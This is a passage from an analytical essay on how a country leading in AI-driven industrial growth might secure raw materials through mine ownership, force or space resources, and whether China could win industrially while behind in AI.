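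Buying foreign mines gives the leader both the ore and the profits from its rising price. A fast-growing economy could outbid everyone for them, and Chinese firms already own mines and refineries from Indonesia to Guinea. But an owner's control depends on the host government. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, so foreign companies that wanted its nickel had to refine it there. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese plant, and European carmakers ran short of basic chips.

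A host government would have more reason to raise taxes on a mine or seize it if the foreign owners' profits doubled every year. Saudi Arabia gradually bought out the American owners of its oil company after the 1973 price rise and had full control by 1980. Early purchases would therefore be safest in allied countries, or where the leader could keep supplying something the host wanted, such as AI.

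### Taking supplies by force

Davidson leaves military force out of his argument, but Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, from artillery shells to drones, and to need few soldiers to use them. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the idea that twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Rich economies have doubled about every 30 years, so this assumes that military technology has advanced along with output. That assumption might not hold in a fast-growing economy, which could add factories much faster than it developed new weapons.

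Governments have considered seizing supplies before. A British intelligence assessment from December 1973, released thirty years later, judged that the United States might consider occupying oilfields in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi, though the United States never tried to. Robots would make occupation more practical because the occupier could run a captured mine without local workers. Attacks could still damage the mine, and other exporters might turn to the leader's rival for protection. China, the most important supplier, has nuclear weapons to deter a seizure.

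Timing also makes force less useful to the leader. In Binder's model, American electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time. The leader would depend most on imports in those years, before its larger industry had produced many more weapons. Later it could make threats more easily, but by then it might have replaced the imports.

### Space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an economy that had used all the sunlight falling on the planet would have room for about thirty more doublings if it could capture the rest. Davidson assumes that raw materials in space would not run short first. He argues that space could make a temporary lead permanent. If a country produced 90% of world output when technology stopped improving, others would eventually catch up with it on Earth. But if it had already claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, its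 lead would last. This follows from the growth models in which isolated economies' outputs end up proportional to their fixed inputs, because the leader would hold most of those inputs.

He is unsure whether a country with 60% of output could take much more than 60% of what is in space. Forethought's podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) lists possible advantages of going first, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn, and materials already in space that wouldn't need launching. It also covers the claim that SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its large rocket, Starship, is flying regularly. Rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, lasers or attacks on launch sites. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim territory in space, though American law lets companies keep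 what they extract there.

The first attempt to move industry off the Earth is the orbital data centre, made up of satellites that carry AI chips and run on sunlight. The US Federal Communications Commission allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million of them on 25 November 2026 (The Straits Times, *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre*). Elon Musk has promised a first launch in late 2027. Mathur's *Data centres in space?* reports that the licence requires 100,000 satellites by November 2035 and 500,000 by November 2038. Adding 400,000 between those deadlines would mean 365 a day. SpaceX's present network has about 11,000 satellites in total. Amazon, which has its own satellite network, told regulators that the full plan could take centuries.

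Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that one gigawatt of data centre on the ground costs about $38 billion over five years, including the chips. In orbit it would cost about $48 billion if launches cost $250 a kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30 billion at $50. Launches now cost about $1,500 a kilogram, so launching one gigawatt would cost more than $60 billion at the weights Forethought assumes. Cheaper launches depend on flying each Starship about ten times or more, and by early 2026 SpaceX had never reflown the upper stage. Forethought expects orbital data centres to be a small share of the total before 2030, but thinks they could house much of the new capacity in the 2030s, when chips may be the limit.

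Orbital data centres would relieve shortages of land, grid connections and cooling water, but they would not help a country short of gallium, since the chips and metal would still come from Earth. Putting as much power in orbit as US power plants now generate would take about 140,000 Starship launches, which would burn roughly a fifth as much natural gas as the US uses in a year. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a policy institute at the University of Virginia, argues that orbital data centres are unlikely to match ground costs soon, but suggests that their strategic value may outweigh the extra expense.

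China is behind the United States in launch but is making progress. Semafor reported in June 2026 that China had not yet developed a reusable rocket. A speaker in Aspen Security Forum's *Out of This World* described the first recovery of a state-owned Long March rocket, but reuse also requires flying the rocket again. China's Three-Body constellation already has 12 satellites in operation and has run one of Alibaba's AI models in orbit. Forethought estimates that Starship's rivals are three to five years behind. If so, the United States would have that long to use its lead in launch to gain a lead in space industry, which is a short time unless that industry grows very fast.

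### An industrial power that is behind in AI

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to human-level AI and still become the dominant industrial power. China is the obvious candidate. They divide the expansion into three phases. At first AI directs human workers, then robots build more robots by themselves, and eventually factories assemble products atom by atom. The first phase favours countries with many factories and factory workers. China has over 100 million manufacturing workers, and the United States has about 13 million.

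China also generates more electricity than the United States. If American generation doubled in four years and again in two, as on Binder's path, it would take about five years to catch up with China's, assuming China's kept growing at its 2025 rate. A three-year lead in AI would therefore be too short for the United States to catch up if China could then adopt the same technology and grow as fast. China might grow faster at first, since it has less industry to rebuild, and its government can save more and override objections to new power plants. Binder argues that if China automated and the United States chose not to, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base.

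Allies would help the United States, but less than their incomes suggest. Together they produce more than half of world output by value but only about a third of the world's electricity, roughly the same share as China. If growth in the first years depends on electricity and machinery, Davidson's bloc might not have a majority of the inputs that matter.

China's weakness is that it imports most of its copper, nickel, cobalt and iron ore, much of it by sea from countries that are friendly to the United States or within reach of the US Navy. An embargo would deprive China's largest suppliers of their best customer, so they would join only if they wanted China to lose or were compensated. China also needs the AI itself, which it could copy or buy if the leader sold access widely. It would have much more trouble if the leader kept its best systems at home and continued to restrict chips.

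The value of an industrial head start falls as growth speeds up. US electricity output is about 1.3 doublings behind China's. Closing that gap would take about five years on Binder's early path, fifteen months if US output doubled every year, and under six weeks if it doubled every month. China's best chance is therefore a long first phase, in which AI is widely available and people still do much of the building. A leader that reached fast-copying robots within a year or two could overtake China, unless a supplier of a small but essential input could stop those robots from multiplying.
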